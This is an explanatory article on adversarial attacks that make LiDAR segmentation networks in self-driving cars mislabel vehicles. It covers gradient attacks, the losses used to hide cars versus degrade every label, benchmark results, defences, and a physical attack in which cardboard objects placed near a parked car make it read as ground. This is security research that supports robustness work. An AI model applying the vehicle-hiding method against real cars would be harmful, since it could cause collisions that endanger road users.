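# Adversarial attacks that hide vehicles from LiDAR segmentation in autonomous driving

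## LiDAR segmentation and the ways to attack it

LiDAR semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as car, road or vegetation, to every point that a laser scanner records. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use it to turn distance measurements into a description of the street. Neural networks do the labelling, and as with other neural networks, an attacker can change their output by altering the input in a calculated way. The points of a parked car may then be labelled as road or vegetation even though the car is in plain view. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe to be the first attack on such a network that works with real objects in a real driving environment.

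### From laser pulse to planner

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) unit sends out pulses of infrared light at many angles and times the echoes. The light travels to the surface and back, so if an echo arrives after time $t$, the surface is at a distance $r = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 133 nanoseconds means the surface is about 20 metres away. The distance and the two angles of the beam give the position $(x, y, z)$ of a point on the surface. The unit also records the strength of the echo, called its intensity, which depends on the surface. One full turn of a rotating unit makes one scan, and the N points in the scan form a point cloud, an array with N rows and four columns for $x$, $y$, $z$ and intensity. The Velodyne HDL-64E, which is used in much of the research, completes ten turns a second and records roughly 100,000 points in each.

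A LiDAR point cloud has gaps because glass may let a pulse through, dark material may absorb it, and a nearer object may block it. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that a LiDAR system treats a missing echo as the absence of an object. Points also become sparser with distance, so a distant car may have only a handful.

Kim and Kaur divide the processing of a scan into stages. Software first cleans and filters the scan and combines it with data from any other kinds of sensor in the car (sensor fusion). The perception stage then labels the points and finds objects. Decision-making chooses between actions such as yielding and changing lanes, path planning works out a route, and the control system steers and sets the speed. The later stages normally work from the output of perception rather than the raw scan, so a wrong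 label can reach them with nothing in the label itself to show that it is wrong. The effect on the car then depends on its other sensors and on the planner.

Segmentation has to be fast. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) count a network as real-time on scans from the HDL-64E if it finishes each scan within 100 milliseconds, before the next arrives. On an embedded computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, the fastest network in their robustness comparison processed 9.2 scans a second, slightly below the 10 needed.

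### Points and boxes

Object detection, a related task, takes the same point cloud and returns a 3D box around each object it finds. Eisl and Halperin (2025), in *Point Cloud Based Scene Segmentation*, consider this too coarse for manoeuvres such as lane changes, because the boxes leave out the ground and everything else between foreground objects. A segmentation network computes a score for each class at every point, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax function, and labels the point with the most probable class. The labels cover the whole scene but do not distinguish individual objects, so two cars parked bumper to bumper form one patch of "car" points until a further step separates them.

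Segmentation can also be a step in obstacle detection. Zhu and colleagues cite the obstacle perception in Baidu Apollo, a driving platform, which uses segmentation to separate foreground from background before it looks for obstacles. In a design like that, mislabelling a car's points can also keep the system from drawing a bounding box around it.

Besides finding obstacles, a car can use the labels to tell where the drivable area ends and the grass or parking bays begin. According to Zhu and colleagues, it depends on segmentation for this where it has no high-definition map or where the street has changed since the last survey. The labels are also useful for mapping. *SuMa++* (2021) describes a system that builds a map from small surface patches and stores the predicted label and its probability with each patch.

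### Three ways to feed a cloud to a network

Image networks slide small filters over a regular grid of pixels. A point cloud has no grid or natural order, so designers represent it in several ways. *LiMoE* (2025) compares the usual representations: raw points, sparse voxels and range images.

PointNet, an early model for raw points, runs the same small network on each point separately. It then takes the maximum of each feature over all points, which gives a summary of the scan that does not depend on the order of the points. The model appends this summary to each point's own features and computes the class scores from both. It does not round any measurements, but a point's own features contain no information about its immediate neighbours. Its successor, PointNet++, groups nearby points to add this information, but Eisl and Halperin judge the search for neighbours too slow for real-time use.

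A voxel network divides space into small cells, usually cubes, and applies 3D filters to them. Most cells are empty, so current designs compute only on the occupied ones. Smaller cells blur small objects less but use more memory. Every point in a cell gets the same label, even if some points belong to a wheel and others to the road beneath it. Cylinder3D, a well-known network of this type, divides space into cylindrical sectors, which suit how a rotating scanner spreads its points.

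The range view treats the scan as a panoramic picture whose pixels hold distances. With $w$ columns and $h$ rows, a point at distance $r$ lands at

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{\arctan(y, x)}{\pi}\right] w, \qquad v = \left[1 - \frac{\arcsin(z/r) + f_{\text{down}}}{f}\right] h,$$

where $f_{\text{down}}$ is the angle that the sensor covers below the horizontal and $f$ is its whole vertical field of view. (*LENet* (2023) prints the upward angle in place of $f_{\text{down}}$; with angles measured as here, only the downward one puts the highest beam in the top row.) For a point at $x = y = 10$ metres the horizontal angle is a quarter of $\pi$, and in an image 2,048 pixels wide the point falls in column 768. Each column covers about 0.18 degrees, or 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres.

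Fast 2D filters then assign the labels. *Hybrid Point Cloud Semantic Compression for Automotive Sensors* (2021) describes one such network, RangeNet++, which projects the scan onto an image of 64 by 2,048 pixels, labels the pixels, carries the labels back to the points, and then compares each point with its nearest neighbours to clean up blurred edges. The last step is needed because several points can fall on one pixel even when they lie metres apart, and the image keeps only one of them. *FRNet* (2023) reports that accuracy drops severely between the labelled image and the restored cloud for several popular range-view networks.

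Many recent designs combine these representations. The choice of representation affects an attack because the same displaced point may stay inside its voxel, cross into the next one, or land on another pixel.

### SemanticKITTI and how it keeps score

Most experiments on attacks use *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019), which adds hand-made labels to every point in the LiDAR recordings of KITTI, an older collection of drives around Karlsruhe in Germany. The labelling took more than 1,700 hours. The dataset has 23,201 scans for training and 20,351 for testing. The test labels are not public, and a server scores submissions. Of the 28 annotated classes, 19 remain for work on single scans after dropping a few catch-all classes and merging moving with stationary objects. The moving and stationary classes are merged because one scan from this sensor contains no information about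 speed.

The standard score compares, for each class $c$, the points that belong to it with the points that the network assigns to it:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{IoU}_c.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. For each class, $TP$ is the number of its points that the network labels correctly, $FP$ is the number of points from other classes that the network assigns to it, and $FN$ is the number of its points that the network misses. The mIoU is the unweighted average of the IoU over the $C$ classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one like road.

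Suppose a scan contains 1,000 car points. The network labels 900 of them correctly, misses 100, and wrongly labels 50 other points as car. The IoU for cars is 900 / (900 + 50 + 100), or 85.7%. If an attack then makes the network label one car, with 300 of the correctly labelled points, as road, the IoU for cars falls to 600 / (600 + 50 + 400), or 57.1%. The mIoU over 19 classes falls by only about 1.5 points, plus a small amount from the lower road IoU. Experiments on hidden vehicles therefore need the IoU for each class.

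Cars are among the easier classes to segment when there is no attacker. The best network that Behley and colleagues tested in 2019 reached an mIoU of 49.9%, with an IoU of 86.4% for cars and 4.7% for motorcyclists. Every method they tested scored lower at greater distances. *HiPFuse* (2026), a network designed for small on-board computers, reaches an mIoU of 63.7% on the same test server. Abou Haidar and colleagues retrained a range of networks and also scored them with all vehicle types merged into one class, so that mistaking a car for a truck is not penalized but mistaking it for road still counts as a safety-relevant failure. By this measure, FRNet scored 97.1% for vehicles and the older SalsaNext scored 86.4%.

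Networks can make serious mistakes even on clean data. The *HiPFuse* paper shows a vehicle from another dataset that two comparison networks labelled mostly as building without any attack. Any claim about an attack therefore needs to include the network's score on the same scenes without the attack.

### The gradient step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $L$, which measures the network's error and is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. To find an adversarial example, an attacker usually keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The attacker chooses the direction of the change using the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises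 as each input value grows.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and every input value moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Attacks like this, which must keep the total change within a fixed size, are called norm-bounded. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is a difference in brightness for an image and a length for the coordinates of a point cloud.

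In a hypothetical example, a point at (10.00, 2.00, −1.00) metres has a 0.90 probability of being "car", and the gradient of the loss with respect to its coordinates is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) per metre. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 metres, FGSM moves the point to (10.05, 1.95, −0.95). The loss rises by about 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.06, which lowers the probability of "car" from 0.90 to about 0.85, so the point is still labelled "car".

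Moving one point therefore has little effect, but a point's label usually depends on many others, and an attacker working on stored data can move them all. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how small changes add up. If the model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01, the shift is 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a network can cope with a noisy sensor and still fail against a much smaller calculated change.

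Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

If a value is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to the limit. With $\alpha$ = 0.02 and an unchanged gradient sign, the first coordinate of the point above would go to 10.02, 10.04 and then 10.06, which the projection would return to 10.05. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test. Their evidence comes from small images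 with one label each, and the results may well differ for a scan with 100,000 points and as many labels.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to point clouds by shifting the points' coordinates. They note that fooling LiDAR networks generally takes larger changes than fooling image networks, and attribute this to depth information, which lets a network learn an object's shape as well as its surface texture.

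As written, both formulas push the network away from the correct label without choosing a wrong one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that this often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The equivalent in driving is labeling a car as a truck, and a planner would brake for either. They instead insert the label the attacker wants and subtract the step, which makes that label more probable. A targeted attack, which for LiDAR is a hiding attack, gives the points of a chosen object or class a different label. An untargeted or degradation attack makes as many labels as possible wrong, regardless of what they become.

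### What the attacker knows and can touch

To compute a gradient, an attacker needs access to the network itself, which researchers call white-box access. Zhu and colleagues think this is realistic, since an attacker could obtain a car of the same model and reverse-engineer its software. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and has to search for a useful change by trial and error. However, adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues describe examples that fool several networks with different designs or training data. An attacker can therefore prepare the change on a substitute network, though it may not work on the target.

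FGSM and PGD edit numbers in a file, which an attacker standing in the street cannot do. To test how much this matters for cameras, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Some of the images no longer fooled it, but a large fraction still did, although nobody had adapted them to printing or photography.

The gap looks wider with LiDAR. The sensor fires its beams in fixed directions, so a physical change can make an echo return sooner, later, weaker or not at all, but it cannot move a point sideways off its beam. The invented FGSM step above does move the point sideways, changing its horizontal angle from 11.3 to 11.0 degrees, which is nearly two columns of the range image.

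Zhu and colleagues describe further difficulties that an attacker faces in traffic. The sensor has to detect whatever the attacker puts into the scene, which will never stand exactly where the calculation assumed. The moving car records a new scan every fraction of a second, and its software may dismiss an odd result in a single scan as a glitch, so the wrong label has to persist across consecutive scans. It also has to persist whichever direction the car approaches from, because the attacker cannot know this in advance.

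## Hiding cars compared with degrading every label

Attacks that hide a whole class of road user began with camera images. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed a single faint noise pattern that removes pedestrians from a network's labelling of street photographs. In the network's output for each training photograph, they gave every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. They then adjusted the noise to bring the network's output close to these edited versions, changing each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255. On photographs outside the training set, the pattern hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels, and 86% of the other pixels kept their labels.

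Raising one of the two percentages tends to lower the other. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so a loss that counts every pixel equally mostly rewards leaving the background unchanged. With such a loss, the noise hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the rest. Metzen and colleagues hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels by giving them a weight of 0.9999 and the background pixels a weight of 0.0001. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the same kind of attack on both cars and pedestrians, in which surrounding labels fill the gap well enough to make the false result look plausible.

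### Three goals

An attacker may want to make a LiDAR segmentation network mislabel points anywhere in the scan, mislabel vehicle points in any way, or assign vehicle points one chosen label. Each goal needs a different loss function and evaluation metric.

Most test suites include only attacks that aim to cause errors anywhere in the scan. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) provides two attacks on segmentation networks, one using gradients and one using only the network's outputs. Both try to degrade the labels of the whole scan, and the only score is mIoU. A strong attack of this type leaves the planner with a useless description of the street. It may also be easier to notice than hiding cars, since software could flag a scan in which most of the road has disappeared.

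An attack on one class may not specify which label should replace it. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* (Ciprián-Sánchez et al., 2025) uses a loss that lowers the predicted probability of a chosen class at all of its points. If the chosen class were cars, the attack would count as a success even if the network merely labeled every car a truck.

The attacker in a hiding attack also chooses the new label, and much of the danger depends on that choice. If the points of a parked car are labeled "road", the planner may treat the space as drivable. If they are labeled "vegetation", the planner may still steer around them, though it might wrongly treat a moving car as stationary. However, software that separates foreground from background before looking for obstacles could put vegetation in the background, and the car would then be missed under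 either label.

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a small demonstration in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*. They used a generative model to produce artificial range images and steered it towards images in which a segmentation network would label road as sidewalk. In the one scene they show, 35.8% of the pixels that the network had labelled road became sidewalk, as intended, and another 13.1% became something else, so the attack caused errors on 48.9% in total.

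### Two losses and one point

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, ran degradation and hiding attacks in one framework, which makes the two easier to compare. Both of their losses use the scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Let $Z_{i,c}$ be the score of class $c$ at point $i$, let $y_i$ be the true class of the point and $t_i$ the class the attacker wants, and let $T$ be the set of attacked points. The two losses are

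$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_{i \in T} \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t_i} Z_{i,j} - Z_{i,t_i},\; 0\Big), \qquad L_{\text{degrade}} = \sum_{i \in T} \max\Big(Z_{i,y_i} - \max_{j \neq y_i} Z_{i,j},\; 0\Big).$$

The hiding loss measures how far the target class trails the best other class, and it reaches zero when the target class leads at every attacked point. The degradation loss measures how far the true class leads its best rival, and it reaches zero when some wrong class has caught up everywhere. For a degradation attack $T$ contains every point in the scan. With $T$ restricted to the vehicle points, the same loss describes an attack that wants any error on vehicles. (Xu and colleagues print signs under which the attacker would maximize the degradation loss, but that would strengthen the correct labels. The formula makes sense as a quantity that the attacker drives to zero.)

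If a car point scores 2.0 for car, 1.8 for road and 3.0 for vegetation, the network labels it vegetation. The degradation loss is max(2.0 − 3.0, 0) = 0, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label gains nothing by perturbing the point further. The hiding loss for the target "road" is max(3.0 − 1.8, 0) = 1.2, so an attacker who wants the car to pass for road still has to raise the road score relative to the vegetation score. If the target were vegetation, the hiding loss would already be 0.

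At any single point, the degradation loss equals the smallest hiding loss over all the wrong classes. Suppose a point scores 4.0 for car, 2.5 for vegetation and 1.5 for road before the attack. Its hiding loss is 1.5 if the target is vegetation and 2.5 if the target is road, and its degradation loss is 1.5. A degradation attack can therefore push each point toward whichever wrong class is closest in score, so a car may break up into patches of truck, building and vegetation. A hiding attack has to give all the points the same label, even where that label scores far below car.

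Both losses stop rewarding changes to a point once it has a label the attacker wants. This is useful because neighbouring points share much of the same input, so a change that helps give one point the wanted label may work against another. Metzen and colleagues had the same problem with pixels, and set the loss to zero wherever the network already gave the wanted label a probability above 75%, so that the gradient came from the remaining pixels.

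Xu and colleagues combined each loss with two ways of limiting the change $R$ to the point cloud $X$. For hiding, these are

$$\min_R\; L_{\text{hide}}(X+R) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; D(R) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \min_R\; D(R) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{hide}}(X+R) + \lambda_2 S(X+R).$$

The norm-bounded attack, on the left, is a version of PGD, and $D(R)$ is the size of the change. The norm-unbounded attack, on the right, has no fixed limit but penalizes larger changes more. The term $S$ adds up the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours, which discourages abrupt jumps, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The unbounded attack could run for up to 1,000 steps and the bounded one for up to 50, so the two differ in computing time as well as in their limits.

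Neither formula contains a term for the labels of points outside $T$. Metzen and colleagues penalized changes to the background, whereas Xu and colleagues changed only the chosen points and then measured the effect on the rest.

### Colour instead of position

The experiments used two datasets in which every point has a colour. S3DIS consists of scanned rooms in three buildings, divided into clouds of 4,096 points and labelled with 13 classes. Semantic3D consists of 30 outdoor scenes recorded with survey-grade laser scanners and labelled with 8 classes. Each scene has more than 100 million points. Xu and colleagues attacked three trained networks: PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net. ResGCN-28 links each point to its neighbours in a graph, and RandLA-Net randomly discards points to handle large clouds.

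In unbounded degradation attacks on ResGCN-28, changing colours reduced average accuracy to 9.04% while altering about 1,635 points per cloud. Changing positions left accuracy at 27.63%, despite altering nearly every point. The gap was narrower with the bounded attack, where accuracy was 12.13% for colour and 16.49% for position.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network groups neighbouring points. Moving a point changes which points it is grouped with, making the effect of the attack's next step hard to predict. They found that over 88% of the neighbouring points changed after an attack on positions. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues later found the same tendency in most of the networks they tested, where attacks needed much smaller changes to colour than to position.

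All later experiments by Xu and colleagues, including every hiding attack, therefore changed only colour. The driving scans in SemanticKITTI contain positions and intensity but no colour, so a network trained on them has no colour input to attack. Xu and colleagues reply that a car can colour its points from camera images through sensor fusion, and that some multispectral LiDAR units record colour directly. Their results apply to networks with colour input, but do not establish how well an attacker could hide a car by moving its points.

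### Cars in an outdoor scan

Two scores describe a hiding attack. The point success rate is the share of attacked points that receive the label the attacker wanted, and the out-of-band accuracy is the share of all other points that the network labels correctly. Suppose a scan has 10,000 points, 300 of them on a car, and the attacker wants the car labeled "road". If the network labels 255 of the car's points road, 30 vegetation and 15 car, the point success rate is 85%, although the network mislabels 95% of the car's points. If it labels 9,215 of the other 9,700 points correctly, the out-of-band accuracy is 95%.

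On Semantic3D, Xu and colleagues tested only the unbounded attack, and only on RandLA-Net, because the other two networks cannot handle clouds of that size. The degradation attack cut average accuracy from 98.25% to 16.00%. Random colour noise of the same size cut it to 79.30%, so most of the damage came from the calculated direction of the change. The attack was set to stop at 12.5%, the accuracy expected from guessing among eight classes. Accuracy after the attack ranged from zero on the most vulnerable cloud to 90.82% on the most resistant.

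For the hiding attack they changed the colours of car points and tried four target classes.

| Label wanted for the car | Point success rate | Out-of-band accuracy | Size of colour change (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High vegetation | 94.26% | 97.95% | 3.61 |
| Low vegetation | 94.86% | 74.18% | 3.60 |
| Natural terrain | 73.96% | 84.76% | 5.61 |
| Man-made terrain | 85.30% | 73.03% | 10.41 |

The attack comes closest to hiding a car cleanly when it relabels the car as high vegetation. Nearly all the car's points changed to that label, and accuracy on the other points was about as high as RandLA-Net's accuracy without an attack. But high vegetation means things like trees, which a planner has reason to avoid. Man-made terrain, which includes pavement, is the most worrying of the four target labels for a car looking for drivable space. Relabelling the car as man-made terrain required a colour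 change almost three times as large as for high vegetation, succeeded on fewer of the car's points, and left more than a quarter of the surrounding points mislabelled.

The two terrain classes were thus harder to reach than the two vegetation classes. Four targets on one network are too few to make this a rule, and the collateral damage does not follow the same order, since low vegetation needed the smallest change and still spoiled many labels elsewhere. Xu and colleagues do not give the out-of-band accuracy of the same clouds before the attack, so the comparison with 98.25% is only approximate. (They also list an overall accuracy beside each out-of-band figure. It is the higher of the two even in cases where over 90% of the attacked points are wrong, which is impossible if both measure agreement with the true labels.)

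A point success rate of 85% also does not mean that 85% of cars vanished, because the attack may have converted most of the points on every car, or all the points on most cars and few on the others. At the average rate, a car with 1,000 points would have 150 without the attacker's target label. A later step might still detect an obstacle if those points are close together, but might discard them as noise if they are scattered. The scores do not show how the unconverted points are distributed, either across cars or within each car.

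### Chairs are harder than windows

In the indoor experiments, the attacks' success depended heavily on the object. Xu and colleagues chose six kinds of object and tried to make the networks label each one as wall. The table gives the point success rates in per cent, with the unbounded attack before the slash and the bounded attack after it.

| Object | PointNet++ | ResGCN-28 | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
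| Window | 93.92 / 81.12 | 95.44 / 65.80 | 95.13 / 82.42 |
| Door | 93.11 / 42.85 | 94.71 / 26.27 | 95.23 / 83.05 |
| Board | 93.16 / 70.58 | 96.08 / 26.20 | 94.29 / 93.95 |
| Bookcase | 93.25 / 42.22 | 90.48 / 7.35 | 95.05 / 91.87 |
| Table | 37.70 / 3.84 | 66.43 / 1.24 | 83.10 / 80.95 |
| Chair | 17.63 / 1.04 | 51.63 / 0.90 | 85.98 / 83.59 |

Windows, doors and boards are flat and lie in or against a wall, so little besides colour distinguishes them from it. Tables and chairs still have a distinct shape when only their colour changes. Xu and colleagues suspect that complex shapes explain the low success rates on tables and chairs, though they did not test this separately.

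The high success rates on cars come from RandLA-Net, which was also the only network that was easy to fool on tables and chairs. PointNet++ and ResGCN-28 might have been as hard to fool on cars as they were on chairs, since a car also has a complex shape and looks nothing like a flat road. Their limits on cloud size ruled out the comparison. The outdoor result should therefore not be taken as typical of segmentation networks.

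The results for RandLA-Net also show that resistance to one attack does not imply resistance to the other. RandLA-Net was the most robust of the three networks under the bounded degradation attack, keeping an average accuracy of 59.60%, against 42.16% for ResGCN-28 and 19.11% for PointNet++. But under the bounded hiding attack it had the highest point success rate for all six objects, so choosing a network by degradation results alone would have meant choosing the one whose objects were easiest to hide. Part of the contrast may come from the set-up, because the networks prepare the clouds differently and the hiding tests on RandLA-Net used clouds with at least 500 points of the attacked class.

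The unbounded degradation attack nearly eliminated the difference between the networks. It reduced all three to below 8% accuracy on average, about the level of guessing among 13 classes, whereas random noise of the same size lowered their accuracy by only 3.5 to 6.2 points.

The damage outside the hidden object varied more. Xu and colleagues call the loss of out-of-band accuracy under the unbounded attack moderate, mostly within 10 points, which holds for RandLA-Net. On PointNet++, however, hiding windows, doors or bookcases lowered out-of-band accuracy from its usual 82.65% to between 52.73% and 58.54%. Hiding chairs left it at 86.09%, but that attack mostly failed, converting only 17.63% of the chair points. A high out-of-band accuracy therefore shows a well-targeted attack only when the point success rate is also high.

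### One class in nineteen

Even an attack that hides every car in the test set barely moves the usual benchmark score. Each of the 19 classes in SemanticKITTI contributes one nineteenth of the mIoU, so if the network misses every car point and the other classes stay as they were, the mIoU falls by

$$\frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{car}}}{19} \;\le\; \frac{100}{19} \approx 5.3 \text{ points}.$$

For a network with an IoU of 86.4% for cars, the loss is 4.5 points.

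Hiding cars also lowers the IoU of the class that receives their points, because those points count as false positives for that class. If 1,000 car points join 20,000 correctly labelled road points, the IoU for road falls from 100% to 95.2%, which lowers the mIoU by another quarter of a point. The effect is large only if the receiving class is rare. With 100 true points instead of 20,000, its IoU would fall to 9.1%, and the mIoU would lose a further 4.8 points. Road is one of the largest classes in a driving scan, so hiding cars as road keeps the mIoU loss close to the limit of 5.3 points.

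By contrast, one degradation attack that Gkillas and colleagues tested lowered mIoU on SemanticKITTI by 30 points. By that measure, it looks about six times as severe as an attack that erases every car.

A large fall in mIoU also does not show how much the IoU for cars fell. Bouras and colleagues reported IoU for individual classes under several degradation attacks, including SegPGD, a variant of PGD for segmentation. They attacked CENet, a range-view network, and then tested the same altered images on RangeNet++. Under one attack at its smallest setting, the IoU on CENet fell from 42.06% to 3.76% for cars and from 65.73% to 50.68% for road. On RangeNet++, the IoU for cars barely changed, from 68.52% to 67.35%, while the IoU for road fell from 66.18% to 30.72%. The scans were artificial and both networks did poorly on them even before the attack, so only the changes are informative. An IoU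 near zero also does not show whether the network labeled the lost cars as road, vegetation or trucks.

### Defences and transfer

Xu and colleagues tested two defences that clean the point cloud before the network processes it. Simple random sampling discards a random subset of points, here about 1%. Statistical outlier removal discards points unusually far from their nearest neighbours, and Xu and colleagues modified it to account for colour as well as position. They chose these methods because both take much less computing time than adversarial training (training on attacked examples).

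Against the bounded degradation attack on ResGCN-28, random sampling raised accuracy from 42.06% to 46.06% and outlier removal raised it to 46.88%. Against the unbounded attack, random sampling raised accuracy from 6.85% to 10.54% and outlier removal raised it to 41.48%. Neither defence brought accuracy back above 70%. The unbounded attack's average change was more than twice as large with outlier removal as without a defence, and larger changes are easier to recognize as outliers.

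They did not test either defence against hiding, and the results may not carry over. In a hiding attack, the altered points sit together on one object. If their colours shift in a similar way, as the smoothness term in the unbounded attack encourages, each point still resembles its neighbours and outlier removal could miss it. Random sampling removes some of a car's points along with others in the scene, but it does not correct the labels of those that remain.

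An attacker without access to the network would have to rely on attacks that transfer from another network, and here too the evidence for degradation is stronger. Xu and colleagues altered 400 clouds to degrade one copy of PointNet++, then tested them on another copy with different weights. Accuracy was 34.35% on the second copy, compared with 7.24% on the first. Clouds altered to degrade ResGCN-28 left PointNet++ with an accuracy of 39.01%. The attack was much weaker after transfer but still harmful. Xu and colleagues did not report whether hidden objects stay hidden when the network changes.

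Metzen and colleagues found that an attack on camera images can degrade a second network's output without producing the labels the attacker chose. Besides hiding pedestrians, they computed a noise pattern that makes a network output one fixed street scene for any photograph. On a second network, PSPNet, this pattern reduced the IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the chosen scene was only 9.5%. For point clouds, Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues report medium to low transfer between networks, for both colour and position. A hiding attack prepared on a substitute network may therefore act as a degradation attack on the real one.

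### Distance from a moving car

All the attacks by Xu and colleagues assume white-box access and alter stored data. Each altered cloud is a single frame, so a new scan would need either a new calculation or a change that works on many scans. One step of the unbounded attack took 0.2 seconds on their workstation, so a full run of 1,000 steps takes more than three minutes. A rotating LiDAR on a car delivers a scan every tenth of a second. Xu and colleagues expect an attacker could prepare one change for a whole sequence, as others have done for images, but they did not try it.

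The outdoor scenes also differ from what a car records. Semantic3D comes from surveying equipment and has roughly a thousand times as many points per scene as one turn of the scanner used for SemanticKITTI. A distant car that appears as a handful of points may be easier or harder to hide than the densely scanned cars in these tests. Xu and colleagues also did not turn their colour changes into paint, stickers or objects that a sensor could record, although Zhu and colleagues had already reported fooling LiDAR segmentation in real driving environments by placing simple objects in the scene.

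## Hiding a parked car with roadside objects

The objects in that attack were mostly small pieces of cardboard on poster stands. Zhu and colleagues stood three of them near a parked car and drove towards it in a vehicle with a LiDAR on the roof. A segmentation network labelled nearly all the parked car's points as ground. Traffic signs and a billboard worked about as well, because the attack depends on the objects' positions and very little on their shapes. Several earlier physical attacks on LiDAR perception used objects with specially computed shapes. Zhu and colleagues argue that such objects are hard to make accurately and look suspicious to people.

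The study's hiding attack aims to make the segmentation model label a vehicle as ground. Its other attack aims to make the model label the road ahead as vegetation, which could make the approaching car stop suddenly or change direction.

### Why a car's labels depend on its surroundings

Xu and colleagues changed the attacked points themselves. Cardboard beside a car does not move the car's points, so it can change their labels only through information that the network takes from other points. Segmentation networks use such information because they combine local features, which describe a point and its immediate surroundings, with global features, which describe the large-scale layout of the scene.

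PointNet is the simplest case, because its points share only the summary of maximum feature values. If $h_j(p)$ is the value of feature $j$ at point $p$, then entry $j$ of the summary before and after an attacker adds a set of points $A$ is

$$g_j = \max_{p \in X} h_j(p), \qquad g'_j = \max\Big(g_j,\; \max_{q \in A} h_j(q)\Big).$$

If the largest value of a feature among several thousand points is 2.0, adding a point on a piece of cardboard with the value 2.6 raises the maximum to 2.6. PointNet uses this maximum when it labels every point, so that one point can affect the labels of all the others, including those on the car.

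The other networks in the study share information in more complicated ways. In a range-view network, for example, the filters mix each pixel with its neighbours, and later layers combine increasingly large regions of the image. A small object can still influence a car's labels, but local evidence from the car's own points can counteract its effect.

Zhu and colleagues divided each scan into blocks of 15 by 15 metres and ran PointNet on each block separately. Its "scene-wide" summary therefore covers only one block, and an added object can affect only the labels in its own block.

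### What the search minimizes

The attacker has to find locations where added objects make the segmentation model label the car's points as ground. Zhu and colleagues represent each object as a small cluster of points and use a computer to search for the best cluster locations before anyone places objects in the street. Their segmentation loss is the hiding loss from the previous section, which adds up how far the score for "ground" is below the highest score among the other classes at each of the car's points. The attacker can change only the locations of the clusters.

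A simpler loss would add up the "ground" scores over the whole car, but a few extreme points could dominate the total. Suppose a car has three points, and the highest-scoring other class scores 5 at each. One arrangement of clusters gives ground scores of 14, 4 and 4, and another gives 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher total, 22 against 18, but it gets only one point classified as ground, while the second gets all three. The segmentation loss is 2 for the first arrangement and 0 for the second, so it favours the second, which hides the car.

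Zhu and colleagues expected this loss to be insufficient for a search that covers a large 3D space and many views of the car. They added a second loss, which they call semantic misleading, to change how the network represents the scene as a whole. It compares the attacked scan with reference scans of streets that have no car ahead:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \min_m \big\| F(X \cup A) - F(R_m) \big\|_2.$$

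$X \cup A$ is the scan with the clusters added, $R_m$ is the $m$-th reference scan, and $F$ extracts the global features. Because the loss takes the minimum over the references, the attacked scan needs to resemble only one of them. If all the local and global features matched those of an empty street, the labels would match too. Controlling every feature is impractical for a scan of this size, so the loss uses only the global features.

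Adding clusters of points can make PointNet's features only partly resemble those of an empty street. PointNet summarizes a scene by keeping the largest value of each feature across all points, so added points can raise a value in the summary but never lower it. Since the clusters cannot remove the evidence of the car, they have to mislead the network by adding evidence of a different scene.

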